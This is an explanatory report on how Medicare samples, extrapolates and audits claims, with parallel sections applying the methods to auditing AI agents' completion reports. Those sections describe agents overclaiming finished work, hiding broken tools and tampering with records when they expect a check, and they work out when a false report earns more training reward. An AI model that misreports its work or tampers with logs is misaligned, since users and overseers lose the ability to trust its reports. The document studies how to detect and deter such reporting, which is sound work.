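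CMS has no other measurement to fill the gap. In November 2026, GAO found that CMS's process for managing risks in traditional Medicare does not assess the likelihood or impact of fraud risks.

### Extrapolating one provider's overpayments

CERT leads to recovery of overpayments only on the claims it samples. To recover more, Medicare's contractors use extrapolation, which applies the error found in a random sample of one provider's claims to all of that provider's claims from the same period. The contractor usually chooses a provider because its billing looks suspicious, but must sample the claims at random. The result applies only to that provider.

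The contractor first defines the universe, for instance every claim a clinic submitted for certain services over two years. It then compiles the sampling frame, the list it will draw from. If the frame leaves out part of the universe, the sample provides no information about that part. The contractor draws claims at random, and reviewers check each one against its records and calculate the overpayment, which is zero for a correct claim.

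Suppose the frame lists 10,000 claims and the contractor samples 100. The mean overpayment in the sample is $40, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary, is $90. A spread that large usually means many claims were correct and a few were overpaid by hundreds of dollars. The simplest projection is $40 times 10,000, or $400,000.

The true mean could be lower than $40, because the draw may have turned up unusually bad claims. Contractors therefore commonly demand a smaller sum, the lower limit of a one-sided 90 percent confidence interval:

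demand = N × (x̄ − t × s / √n)

Here N is the number of claims in the frame, x̄ the mean overpayment, s the standard deviation and n the sample size. For a sample of 100, the multiplier t is about 1.29 and the standard error, s / √n, is $90 / 10 = $9. The lower limit is $40 − 1.29 × $9 = $28.39 per claim, so the demand for all N claims is about $284,000. Fallon Health, an insurer that follows Medicare's practice, describes the lower limit as a benefit to providers. If the formula's assumptions hold, about nine samples in ten will produce a demand no larger than the true overpayment.

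A larger sample raises the demand. With 400 claims and the same mean and standard deviation, the standard error falls to $4.50 and the demand rises to about $342,000. A contractor that uses a small sample therefore gives up money it could probably have justified demanding.

### The law and the objections

Congress limited extrapolation in 2003, when section 935(a) of that year's Medicare law added section 1893(f)(3) to the Social Security Act. CMS's *Change in Statistical Sampling Instructions* (2005) put the limit into practice. A contractor may extrapolate only if the provider has a sustained or high level of payment error, or if documented attempts to teach the provider correct billing have failed. Providers cannot appeal a finding of sustained or high error, but they can contest the decisions on individual claims and the way the contractor drew and projected the sample.

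The detailed instructions are in chapter 8 of CMS's *Medicare Program Integrity Manual*, and CMS revised the section on sampling effective January 2019. The lawyers Young and Cosgriff (2019) wrote in *CMS Makes Significant Changes in Statistical Sampling Methodology for Overpayment Estimation* that the revision gave providers more opportunity to test whether a contractor's method was appropriate. RACmonitor's *New Medicare Program Integrity Manual Favors Auditors, Not Providers* took the opposite view. The revision also added CMS approval as a step before contractors issue a findings letter, according to Eli's Hospice Insider's *Industry Note*.

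Providers object most to the size of the demands. In the example, reviewers found $4,000 in overpayments and the clinic received a bill for $284,000. Some extrapolations are large enough to bankrupt a provider, according to ICD10monitor's *The Evolution of the Medicare Program Integrity Manual*, which adds that statisticians hired for the defence are "almost uniformly horrified" by the auditors' work. Providers pay these statisticians, but their criticism may still be correct. But without extrapolation, a contractor would have to review all 10,000 claims to recover more than the $4,000, and few providers would have much to fear from an audit.

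A second objection comes from Craig Smith, a lawyer quoted by AAPC, who complained that in January 2001 Medicare replaced a strict minimum sample size with vague instructions that size is only one factor in precision. The formula addresses much of this complaint, because a small sample lowers the repayment Medicare demands. With 30 claims instead of 100, the clinic would owe about $185,000.

But the lower limit protects the clinic only against bad luck in the draw. It does nothing about a faulty frame or a mistaken reviewer. Each sampled claim in the example stands for 100 others, so if a reviewer wrongly rejects one $400 claim, the simple projection rises by $40,000. Since most CERT errors involve documentation, a clinic could also end up repaying a large sum for care it delivered and recorded poorly. Medicare's answer is that adequate records are a condition of payment. That is a fair reason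 to ask for the money back, but it is no evidence that the services were phantom.

### How many agent reports to check

The method transfers to agents fairly directly. A company can list every completion report from a given month, draw some at random, and check each against its execution log and end state. It has an advantage over CERT because it already holds the logs and doesn't have to ask the agent for them. If it has deleted some logs, it should still keep those reports in the list and count any it draws as undetermined, so that the results show how many reports it couldn't check. If a check of 149 reports finds 3 overclaims and 10 reports that nobody can verify, the overclaim rate in the sample is between 2.0 and 8.7 percent, and CERT would in effect publish the higher figure.

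Sampling also gives the reviewer time to check each report in depth. With 149 reports instead of 10,000, the reviewer can run the finished program and write new tests for it, which can expose existing tests that the log records as passes but that check little or nothing.

The figure of 149 comes from asking how large a sample must be to have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one overclaim, if 2 percent of all reports are overclaims. That rate is close to the 1.8 percent of SWE-chat sessions in which Transluce found severe overselling. Each report has a 0.98 chance of being free of overclaims, so the chance that *n* independent reports are all free of them is 0.98ⁿ. This must be no more than 0.05:

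0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) = 148.3

So the reviewer needs 149 reports, assuming they recognise every overclaim in the sample. If they catch only 70 percent of overclaims, then at a true rate of 2 percent they will find one in only 1.4 percent of reports, and they need a larger sample.

| True overclaim rate | Reports needed if the reviewer catches every overclaim | Reports needed if the reviewer catches 70% |
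|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 2% | 149 | 213 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |

Measuring the rate takes a much larger sample than finding one case. To estimate a 2 percent rate to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence, the reviewer needs about 750 reports.

The overclaim rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no overclaims. The usual margin of error is useless here, because a sample with no variation has a standard deviation of zero and so a margin of zero. Solving the same inequality for the rate instead of the sample size gives an upper limit. For a small rate *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean reports, the rate is probably below 1 percent. A manager who spot-checks only 20 reports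 and finds them all accurate has learned rather little, because the rate could still be about 14 percent (the approximation gives 15).

Extrapolation also works for agents' reports, but the user needs the upper limit of the interval. If 3 of 149 sampled reports are overclaims, the projection to 10,000 reports is about 200 overclaims, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 40 to 580. Medicare bases its demand on a lower limit because it is taking money from a provider who may owe less than the projected amount. A user deciding whether to rely on an agent should plan for a number closer to 580.

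The projection is also less useful to the user than to Medicare. Medicare can recover $284,000 without knowing which of the unsampled claims were wrong. A user who learns that about 200 reports are false can use the estimate to justify a refund from the vendor or a change of agent, but someone still has to find those reports before anyone can repair the unfinished work.

### When copies of a model fail together

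All of these sample sizes assume that one report's accuracy is independent of the next one's. Errors in medical billing are not fully independent, since a clinic that misunderstands a code will get it wrong on every claim that uses it. Agents' errors are even less independent, because a company may run thousands of copies of one model with the same instructions and tools. If a reading tool breaks one afternoon and the model tends not to mention such failures, every report from that afternoon may be false in the same way.

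If the company randomly picks 149 individual reports from 10,000 finished ones, it can validly project the result to all 10,000, even if the errors cluster. Clustering becomes a problem when the reviewer checks whole batches, which is tempting because the reports in a batch share a folder and a set-up, or when the company uses this month's reports to predict next month's.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. Suppose a batch contains *m* reports, each with variance σ², and any two reports in the batch have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, an overclaim in one report is no guide to the others. If *r* is 1, the whole batch is right or wrong together. The variance of the batch total is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances:

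mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²

Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the batch average:

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the reports were independent, the variance would be σ² / *m*. The factor in square brackets, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, is the design effect. Dividing the number of reports by the design effect gives the number of independent reports that would be equally precise.

Suppose a company samples 1,000 reports in 50 batches of 20, with a correlation of 0.3 within batches. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 reports give about as much information as 149 independent ones. For an overclaim rate of 2 percent, the margin of error grows from about 0.9 to about 2.2 percentage points. If the company ignored the clustering, it would think its estimate was precise, even though it could barely distinguish a rate of 2 percent from one of 4 percent.

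Clustering also weakens a clean result. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent for 1,000 reports, but 2 percent for the effective sample size of 149. The second figure is more sensible. Suppose a fault affects only some batches, and 30 percent of the reports in those batches are overclaims. A reviewer who checks all 20 reports in a faulty batch will almost certainly notice. But 50 clean batches only rule out the possibility that more than about 6 percent of batches (3/50) are faulty. At that limit, 1.8 percent of all reports would be overclaims, which is close to the 2 percent figure.

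The correlation of 0.3 is assumed for this example, and a company can estimate its own correlation from how much the overclaim rate varies between batches. If the correlation is substantial, the reviewer should check fewer reports per batch and more batches. Checking five reports from each of the 50 batches takes a quarter of the work, and with a design effect of 2.2, those 250 reports provide as much information as about 114 independent reports, or three quarters of the earlier total. Adding reports within the same 50 batches can never provide more information than 50/0.3, or about 167, independent reports, while one report from each of 149 unrelated batches provides as much as 149.

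The same problem affects AI reviewers. Suppose two AI reviewers read every sampled report, and each misses 20 percent of overclaims. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent of overclaims get past both. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the full 20 percent may get past both, and their agreement will look reassuring. The OverclaimBench judge's repeated verdicts also agree closely, which is evidence that the judge is consistent but not that it is accurate. CMS pays a separate contractor to review CERT claims. A company that uses an AI reviewer should similarly choose a different model from the one that did the work, and have a person check some of its verdicts. The person's check is the safer precaution, because different models may still share blind spots.

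Reports from one version of a model are correlated because they share that version's tendencies, and spreading the sample over many batches cannot remove that correlation. When the vendor updates the model, the old sample may no longer describe the new reports. Medicare can tolerate slow measurement because its mix of providers and rules changes gradually. The health department published its fiscal 2025 rate in January 2026, at least 18 months after providers submitted the claims. A company that took that long to audit its agents could easily be measuring a model it no longer used.

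## Recovery audits of hospital stays: how audits change behaviour

Medicare uses its random sample to estimate how much money it pays out improperly, but recovers very little of that money this way. To get more back, it hires private firms called recovery audit contractors, which look for overpayments and keep a percentage of what they reclaim. In *Monitoring for Waste*, Maggie Shi (2023) found that the reclaimed money was a small part of what these audits saved. Most of the savings came from stays that hospitals stopped billing for once audits became more likely.

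Shi, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied audits that judged whether patients had needed to be admitted to hospital. Nobody doubted that the stays had taken place, so her results show how providers respond to audits in general, but not how well audits deter billing for services that never happened.

### Why hospitals admitted patients for short stays

Medicare pays a hospital a fixed amount for an inpatient stay. The amount depends mainly on the diagnosis and its severity, and usually not on how long the patient stays, so short stays are profitable. The hospital can instead place the patient under observation and treat them as an outpatient, usually for less than 48 hours, while a doctor decides whether to admit them. Patients often can't tell the two kinds of stay apart, but for diagnoses that appear in both, Medicare paid two to three times as much for an inpatient stay, as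 Shi explains in an appendix.

In 2011 Medicare allowed its four audit firms to reclaim payments for unnecessary inpatient stays. Each firm's software picked out suspicious claims, and a nurse or medical coder then asked the hospital for the records. Of the manual reviews in 2011, 57 percent found no error, 37 percent found an overpayment and 6 percent an underpayment. Hospitals had to repay overpayments but paid no fine. The total reclaimed rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012.

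### Comparing neighbouring hospitals

Shi compared hospitals on either side of the borders between the firms' regions. A general comparison of heavily and lightly audited hospitals would be misleading, because the firms chose hospitals where they expected to find errors. Near the borders, hospitals a short drive apart could face very different audit rates, because some firms audited much more than others. In 2011, the local firm audited 1.44 percent of admissions at one Oklahoma hospital, while the rate at Kansas hospitals within 100 miles averaged 5.42 percent.

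Shi compared 510 hospitals near these borders with their neighbours on the other side, using data from 2007 to 2015. She used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed after 2011, so that permanent differences between them cancel out. This method assumes that neighbouring hospitals would have followed the same trend without the audits, as they had before 2011. A firm might still have singled out a hospital whose admissions were already falling, so Shi predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state, which reflects the firm's general habits and not that hospital's record.

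The average hospital in this group had 2.2 percent of its admissions audited in 2011. Each additional percentage point audited reduced admissions by 1.1 percent in 2011 and by 1.9 percent in 2012 and 2013. Stays of two days or less fell by 4.6 percent in 2012, while longer stays hardly changed. Audits fell sharply in 2014, but Shi found no rebound in admissions. Her estimates for all admissions in 2014 and 2015 are too imprecise to rule out a full recovery. The evidence for a lasting reduction is better for short stays, which were still more than 2 percent lower.

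Hospitals also bought software that compares a patient's record with the insurer's rules and advises whether an admission would qualify. In 2010, 59 percent of hospitals had it. An extra percentage point of auditing made a hospital 2.2 percentage points more likely to install or upgrade it in 2012. Administrative costs rose by 1.5 percent in 2011 but fell back after about a year, which suggests that hospitals spent mainly on new systems rather than on answering auditors' letters. The software may explain why admissions stayed down, since hospitals had little reason to remove it when the audits slowed.

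The full drop in admissions took two years. Shi contrasts this with studies of Medicare fraud, in which spending dropped almost immediately after a crackdown. The slower response suggests that hospitals had been misjudging some of these admissions rather than knowingly billing for unnecessary care.

### What a dollar of auditing saved

Shi reports two values for each headline figure because in 2014 Medicare offered hospitals 68 percent of the value of their disputed claims if they dropped their appeals. She calculated the savings once as if Medicare had returned 68 percent of all the money it reclaimed, and once as if it had kept all of that money. The table shows the effect per hospital, up to 2015, of raising the 2011 audit rate by one percentage point.

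| | Medicare returned 68% | Medicare kept everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the audits to Medicare | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Money reclaimed | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Total savings, including deterred stays | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Savings per dollar of auditing | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from deterrence | 89% | 72% |
| Hospitals' compliance costs per $1,000 saved | $218 | $178 |

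The settlement covered only claims under appeal, so the true figures probably lie between the two columns. Deterrence accounts for most of the savings in both columns. Policymakers had judged the program only by the money it recovered, which left out most of its value. Shi estimates national savings from 2011 to 2015 at $9.28 billion, under assumptions she calls fairly strong.

### Patients who arrived around midnight

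To find out whether fewer admissions harmed patients, Shi used a change in the audit rules. Under the Two-Midnights rule, which took effect in October 2013, Medicare would generally pay for an inpatient stay if the doctor expected the patient to need hospital care across two midnights, according to CMS's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Auditors could no longer question the medical necessity of a stay that crossed two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival in the emergency department. Two similar patients could therefore carry different audit risks if one arrived at 11:30 p.m., 24.5 hours before the second midnight, and the other arrived an hour later, 47.5 hours before it.

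Shi compared Medicare patients who arrived at Florida emergency departments in the three hours before midnight with those who arrived in the three hours after. Once the rule took effect, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit the after-midnight patients and 0.7 points more likely to keep them under observation. The share sent home did not change, and the after-midnight patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. Hospitals cut admissions most, by up to 25 percent, for patients of medium severity, who did not return more often either.

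This is reassuring, but most of the affected patients stayed in hospital under a different billing category, so the comparison can't show what would happen if hospitals sent them home. The Florida data also don't record deaths after a visit. Shi found no increase in deaths in Medicare's own data, but she treats that result as suggestive because those data don't reliably identify emergency visits.

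### How a published exemption redirects behaviour

Under the rule, hospitals knew in advance which stays the auditors would not review. Between spring 2013 and spring 2014, the share of patients admitted fell from 42 to 41 percent among those who arrived after midnight and rose from 40 to 41 percent among those who arrived before midnight. Shi suggests the rise may reflect the lower audit risk for these patients.

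HHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Remain Under Medicare's 2-Midnight Hospital Policy* compared hospital claims nationwide in the years before and after the rule. Inpatient stays fell 2.8 percent and outpatient stays rose 8.1 percent, according to HealthLeaders, though other changes may have contributed.

Shi found no sign in the Florida data that hospitals stretched stays to escape scrutiny, which policymakers had worried about. Patients who arrived after midnight did not have extra charges, diagnoses or procedures, and recorded arrivals did not cluster just before midnight. Staff log the arrival time as the patient walks in, so they would have to falsify it deliberately to make it earlier.

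Hospitals also kept billing for stays that did not qualify for the exemption. HHS OIG's *CMS Could Strengthen Program Safeguards To Prevent and Detect Improper Medicare Payments* reports that Medicare paid almost $2.9 billion for potentially inappropriate short stays in fiscal year 2014. From 2016 to 2020, the organisations then reviewing short stays denied $49.2 million, or 0.6 percent of the estimated $7.8 billion in improper short-stay payments. With so few denials, hospitals had little financial reason to follow the rule. Since September 2025, Medicare's claims contractors have reviewed a sample of these claims before payment, according to CMS's *Inpatient Hospital Reviews*.

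A company that audits AI agents could create the same problem if it exempted, for example, every report that comes with a passing test log, because this would reward tests that check little. An exemption for jobs under ten minutes would be safer if the software around the agent measured the time. Even then, the company should keep checking a few exempt reports at random.

### Paying auditors by results

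The audit firms earned 9 to 12.5 percent of the money they reclaimed, after appeals. A firm that denied a $10,000 stay could earn $900 to $1,250, while a review that found no error took about as much work and earned nothing. This gave auditors a reason to look for expensive errors, but also to deny borderline claims. During the pilot, a firm could keep its fee even if it lost at a later stage of appeal. The national program ended that, according to Part B Insider's *RACs Can No Longer Keep Fees After Losing Appeals, CMS Says*.

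Hospitals complained that the audits were too aggressive, and they appealed in bulk. Appeals reaching an administrative judge rose by 500 percent between 2011 and 2013, and the backlog had reached 800,000 by mid-2014. Medicare paused almost all of the audits that year. Under the 68 percent settlement, hospitals dropped almost 350,000 appeals in exchange for $1.5 billion. Neither the volume of appeals nor the settlement shows how many denials were wrong, because hospitals had coordinated their appeals to overwhelm the system and the settlement did not decide individual cases.

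One plainly fair complaint was that hospitals had only one year to bill for a service, while auditors could look back three years. By the time an auditor decided that a patient should have been an outpatient, it could be too late for the hospital to bill for outpatient care, and the hospital would lose the whole payment for care it had provided. CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* limited these reviews to six months after the service if the hospital had billed within three months.

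Medicare also changed the auditors' incentives. From May 2015, at least 95 percent of a firm's decisions had to be accurate, and fewer than 10 percent of its denials could be overturned at the first appeal, not counting denials for missing documents. From October 2016, firms received their fee only after the second level of appeal was over, according to CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (2017). Healthcare Dive reported that one firm, CGI, had sued over the delayed payment and did not return under the new contracts.

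Providers with more denials now receive more requests for records. McKnight's reported that a provider with a denial rate of 3 percent or less gets no requests for the next three 45-day cycles. This rewards accurate billing, but the provider also learns that it has about four months without these audits.

Recovery audits are now much smaller. MedPAC reports that the audits identified $227.8 million in savings in fiscal year 2024. CMS's *Statement of Work* (2025), the contract for three of the five audit regions, requires firms to select the claims most likely to be wrong and forbids random selection except to establish an error rate. Unlike results from the annual random sample, their findings therefore can't be projected to other claims.

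### When a false report pays

Suppose an AI agent finishes part of a job during training. It can report the partial work honestly, for a score of 0.4, or claim to have finished. An undetected overclaim scores 1 and a detected one scores −1. If the grader detects overclaims with probability *p*, the average score for an overclaim is:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

Overclaiming pays when this is more than 0.4:

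1 − 2p > 0.4

p < 0.3

So an agent gains from overclaiming as long as the grader detects fewer than 30 percent of overclaims. A grader that recognises 70 percent of the overclaims it examines would have to examine 43 percent of reports to detect 30 percent of all overclaims.

More generally, if an honest partial report scores *H* and a detected overclaim scores −*L*, overclaiming has a higher expected score than honest reporting when *p* is below (1 − *H*) / (1 + *L*). The table gives this threshold for several scores.

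| Score for an honest partial report | Detected overclaim scores 0 | Detected overclaim scores −1 | Detected overclaim scores −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5% | 2% |

The column with a score of 0 resembles Medicare's audits, in which the hospital only had to repay. When repayment is the only penalty, billing for a phantom service is profitable at any detection rate below 100 percent, because the service costs the hospital almost nothing and not billing for it earns nothing.

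Hospital stays are less extreme, but the same arithmetic makes Shi's result surprising. If an inpatient stay pays two to three times as much as observation and costs about the same, a hospital would earn more from observation only if it had more than a 50 to 67 percent chance of losing the whole inpatient payment. In Shi's sample, auditors examined 2.2 percent of stays in 2011 and demanded money back in 41 percent of those audits. Even if they had audited only short stays, the chance of a demand would have been only about 3 percent. The expected loss of payment was too small to explain why hospitals cut back. They may have feared more audits or wanted to avoid the paperwork, and the new software may have helped them correct honest misjudgements. A model in training is affected only by its score, so a developer should not count on a 3 percent detection rate to have the same effect.

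Raising the score for honest partial work lowers the detection rate needed to deter overclaiming, but if that score is 0.9, the agent gains little by finishing the job. A harsher penalty also lowers the rate needed, but it makes the grader's mistakes matter more. With a penalty of 20 and a score of 0.4 for honest partial work, the grader needs to detect 2.9 percent of overclaims. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of honest reports, the average score for honest reports falls to −0.62, and the grader has to detect 7.7 percent of overclaims. False accusations make honesty less rewarding, which is a good reason for Medicare to limit how many denials its auditors can lose on appeal.

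### Reaching the agent through training or the vendor

A deployed agent pays no fine, and a user's complaint about a false report does not change the model or affect the next copy. A penalty can affect later reports only if the developer uses it in training or the vendor loses money.

In training, the detection rate has to be high enough for each kind of task. Suppose a grader catches 90 percent of invented documents but only 5 percent of concealed tool failures. If the two are equally common, it catches 47.5 percent overall, well above the 30 percent threshold, yet a model would still get more reward on average by concealing a tool failure than by admitting it. Uneven detection could explain why GPT-5 was honest about missing documents but often concealed a broken reading tool, though the results don't include the detection rates used in training. A penalty may also change what a model writes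 without changing what it does.

In Anthropic's own test, its newer models write far fewer dishonest summaries than its older ones. But the models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from penalising false reports.

There is less evidence on whether it helps to tell an agent that someone may check its report. The instruction that Guo and colleagues tested did help, but they did not vary the stated chance of a check. Expecting a check can also lead agents to try to tamper with their records, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

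A direct test would be fairly cheap. A researcher could give three groups of agents the same long file reviews, telling one group nothing about audits, the second that the chance of an audit is 5 percent, and the third that it is 50 percent, and then check every report. If the usual rate of false claims is 36 percent, as in OverclaimBench, about 330 runs per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 26 percent. The researcher should store the logs where the agents can't alter them.

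The vendor is a closer match for Shi's hospitals because it can spend money to avoid future losses. It could retrain the model or add a program that compares each completion report with the execution log before the user sees it, much as hospitals installed software to check admissions.

How much the vendor can lose depends on the contract. Suppose it charges $5 per job and refunds the fee for each overclaim the user finds. If the user checks 149 of 10,000 reports, the vendor will refund only about 1.5 percent of the fees it earned on false reports. But the contract could let the user extrapolate from a random sample, as Medicare does. Each overclaim in the sample would then stand for about 67 reports and cost the vendor about $336. On average, the vendor would refund all the fees it earned on false reports.

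### Who pays the auditor

An auditor paid on commission has good reason to search hard, but also to report doubtful cases as overclaims and to concentrate on expensive jobs. The auditor would have little reason to check cheap jobs, even though an AI agent that deletes a file during a $5 job can do far more than $5 of damage. Medicare's current contract forbids audit firms from selecting a claim only because it is expensive. Medicare has nevertheless extended commissions to companies that review some services in advance, paying them a share of the spending they prevent.

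Developers that audit their own agents have the opposite incentive, because a low overclaim rate helps them sell the product. They also have the best access, including to training records that no customer can see. An outside assessor on a fixed fee earns the same whatever it finds, but if the developer pays the fee and controls access to the logs, the assessor could lose its next contract over a harsh report. A company that uses agents can avoid this by hiring the assessor itself and supplying its own logs, though it still won't see how the developer trained the model.

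The company should also have a second reviewer recheck a sample of the auditor's decisions, chosen according to how the auditor is paid. Auditors on commission are more likely to report an overclaim that isn't there, so the reviewer should concentrate on the overclaims they report. Developers' own auditors, and assessors who depend on a developer for work, are more likely to clear a report that contains one, so the reviewer should concentrate on the reports they cleared.

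## Doctors who billed over 100 hours a week: finding implausible claims

Auditors often use anomaly detection to choose which claims to examine, flagging those that differ from the claims of similar providers or exceed what is possible. This costs little because it uses only claims the payer already holds. But problems in the data can also produce implausible numbers, as economists found when they estimated how many hours doctors were billing for.

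### Turning billing codes into hours

In *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, Fang and Gong (2017) looked for doctors who billed Medicare for more work than they could have done. They used public data on what 623,959 doctors and other individual providers billed to traditional Medicare in 2012 and 2013, and converted each billing code into minutes.

Some codes come with a typical time. For example, a doctor billing a new patient's office visit could choose among five codes, from a 10-minute visit at $31 to a 60-minute visit at $146. For codes without a time, Fang and Gong used Medicare's "work relative value units", which rate how much work a service takes, mainly in time. They calculated the average minutes per unit from the timed codes and applied it to the rest. When they had several estimates for a code, they used the shortest. A quarter of the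 codes ended up with no time and added nothing to a doctor's hours.

They then added up each doctor's year:

hours per week = (1/51) × Σⱼ (hours for service *j* × number of times billed)

Dividing by 51 weeks assumes that the doctor took about a week off. Suppose a doctor bills 6,000 visits at 45 minutes and 2,000 at 30 minutes. That is 5,500 hours a year, or 108 a week. If she had billed all 8,000 visits at 30 minutes, the total would be 78 hours a week. The method can therefore detect both phantom services and upcoding, but it can't distinguish between them.

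Fang and Gong flagged 2,292 doctors in 2012 and 2,120 in 2013 for billing more than 100 hours a week. That was a little under 3 percent of the doctors who billed at least 20 hours a week. About 600 doctors billed more than the 168 hours in a week. These hours cover only services billed to traditional Medicare, which accounts for less than a third of an average doctor's services. Fang and Gong's 2016 working paper adds a benchmark from a national survey of doctors' offices, in which no doctor spent more than 50 hours a week on Medicare patients.

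### Did flagged doctors favour higher-paying codes?

Long hours alone don't show that a doctor was overbilling for money, so Fang and Gong also examined which codes the flagged doctors chose. They grouped codes for different levels of the same service, such as the five levels of office visit, and compared the flagged doctors' choices with those of other doctors.

Flagged doctors billed higher-level codes disproportionately often when moving up a level brought an above-average increase in work units, and so usually in pay. They billed each middle-level code 231 more times a year, and each top-level code 77 more times, than their generally higher volume would explain. When the increase was below average, they billed each middle-level and top-level code over 110 fewer times a year than their volume would explain. An honest doctor with unusually sick patients would have little reason to follow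 this pattern.

Flagged doctors also earned about $43 less per billed hour than other doctors, who averaged $162. Fang and Gong took this as a sign that many of the hours were fictitious. Optometrists made up 25 percent of the doctors flagged in 2012, but under 2 percent of the comparison group. It isn't obvious why optometrists in particular would bill for impossible weeks.

### Ninety days of follow-up counted as ninety operations

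Matsumoto (2020), in a comment on *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, gives a largely innocent explanation for the optometrists' billing. Medicare pays for cataract surgery as a package that includes 90 days of follow-up care. Often a surgeon operates and another practitioner handles the follow-up. Both bill under the surgery's code, with a modifier (a short extra code) to show who did what. Some practitioners who provide only the follow-up enter the number of days in the box for the number of services.

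The public data have no modifiers, so Fang and Gong's method treated 90 days of follow-up as 90 complete cataract operations. That turned about 1.7 units of work into 766.8, roughly 450 times as much. Medicare's payments show that this was an error. On follow-up claims for the most common cataract operation, flagged doctors reported an average of 39 services and other busy doctors about 10, but Medicare paid the two groups nearly the same amount per claim, $56 and $51. Whether a practitioner enters days as the number of services seems to depend mostly on which regional contractor processes the claims.

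This could also explain part of the low hourly earnings. The payments in the data are real, so if the hours are inflated, pay per hour will look too low whether or not anyone cheated.

Matsumoto found two more sources of overcounting. When several doctors share a procedure, the method counts the whole procedure for each of them. When a surgeon performs two procedures in one session, it counts the full time for both, although the preparation and aftercare overlap.

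The minutes were wrong too. Fang and Gong believed that one of their sources contained times measured on site by the Urban Institute, a research organisation. The source was an interim report written before the institute had any measurements, so it used Medicare's existing times. Those come from surveys of doctors, who have a reason to exaggerate because longer times can lead to higher pay. The finished study covered only 60 of the 112 planned codes, at three sites, and measured only the procedure itself. Errors in Fang and Gong's computer code also inflated some of the other times.

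To estimate the combined effect, Matsumoto used detailed claims, including modifiers, for a random 5 percent of Medicare patients in 2013, and scaled up each doctor's hours. With the original method, 2,614 doctors exceeded 100 hours a week. Correcting the service counts reduced this to 1,514, and also correcting the times reduced it to 975, a fall of 63 percent. Among the doctors Fang and Gong had flagged, the number fell by 55 percent. Even the remaining flags are uncertain, because many involve services that a doctor can bill without personally doing all the work.

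### Fang and Gong's reply

In *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked: Reply* (2020), Fang and Gong acknowledged errors but argued that their main findings still held. They reran the analysis with corrected times and published the results in an appendix. The number of flagged doctors fell by about 20 percent, to 1,845 in 2012 and 1,683 in 2013. The number of pathologists flagged for 2012 fell from 71 to at most one, because nearly all their codes had a corrected time of zero.

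The appendix describes the findings as qualitatively the same, which is mostly fair. Flagged doctors still favoured middle-level codes where the extra pay was large. But their extra use of top-level codes fell from 77 claims to 36, with a standard error of 34, so the remaining excess could easily be due to chance. The rerun also used the same public data, which counts follow-up days as operations, and optometrists still topped the list.

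Fang and Gong also criticised Matsumoto's sample. It covered only 5 percent of patients, so chance could push a doctor's estimated hours above or below the limit, and 743 of the 2,614 doctors he flagged had not been on their list. He also scaled up hours in proportion to payments, although the ratio of payment to working time differs between services. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure of 63 percent, but they don't make the original count correct, because the cataract error is clear from the payments.

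Both sides agree that a regulator with all the claims could do better. Medicare has the modifiers, so it can count services correctly before adding up each doctor's hours.

### Medicare's Fraud Prevention System

Medicare runs checks of this kind. HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Performance Measures* explains that a 2010 law required the health department to use predictive models against improper claims. CMS launched its Fraud Prevention System in 2011.

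The system gives providers risk scores based on their billing. CMS and its contractors use some models that detect sudden spikes in billing, compare providers with others in the same specialty or area, or check whether patients live implausibly far away. Other models map the links between providers who refer patients to each other. According to GAO, one rule flags providers whose claims exceed 24 hours of care in a single day, which is a much tighter limit than a yearly average.

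A flag only starts an investigation by a regional contractor. CMS officials told GAO that they have no authority to deny a claim based on data analysis alone. The system automatically denies some claims, but only those that break a specific rule.

GAO reported in 2017 that 22 percent of the contractors' fraud investigations in fiscal year 2016 began with a lead from the system. Contractors said that the system helped them find and rank suspects faster, but that gathering evidence took as long as before. The system's automatic denials saved $20.4 million that fiscal year, and suspending payments to 90 providers saved an estimated $6.7 million.

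The amounts are now much larger, but it is hard to tell how much the models contributed. Brandt (2026) told Congress that CMS had suspended $5.7 billion in suspected fraudulent payments in 2025, and credited analytics together with cooperation between agencies and with law enforcement. The inspector general had earlier warned that CMS might be unable to trace savings to particular models, according to Health Data Management's *OIG: Medicare Fraud Prevention System needs improvement*. CMS now records the leads and penalties that each model produces, and uses the results to update or retire models. CMS can use these records to measure how often a lead results in action, but not how much fraud the models miss.

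### Ranking hospitals without examples of fraud

A detector trained on known fraud will tend to find the kinds of fraud that investigators already look for. *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud* (Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu, 2025) tests an unsupervised method, which uses no examples of fraud. It looks for hospitals that differ from others in ways that earn them more money.

They ranked 2,207 hospitals using 7.3 million Medicare claims from 2017. One part of the method searches for unusual combinations of diagnosis and procedure codes. Another estimates how much a hospital's patients cost beyond what their previous five years of medical history would predict. A third compares each hospital with others that treat similar patients or provide similar services:

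excess per claim = Σ꜀ cost(*c*) × (hospital's share of code *c* − peers' share of code *c*)

Suppose a hospital bills 35 percent of its stays under a code for severe complications, and its peers bill 20 percent. If that code pays $4,000 more than the code its peers use instead, the excess averages 0.15 × $4,000, or $600 per stay. The final ranking combines eight lists by a voting procedure.

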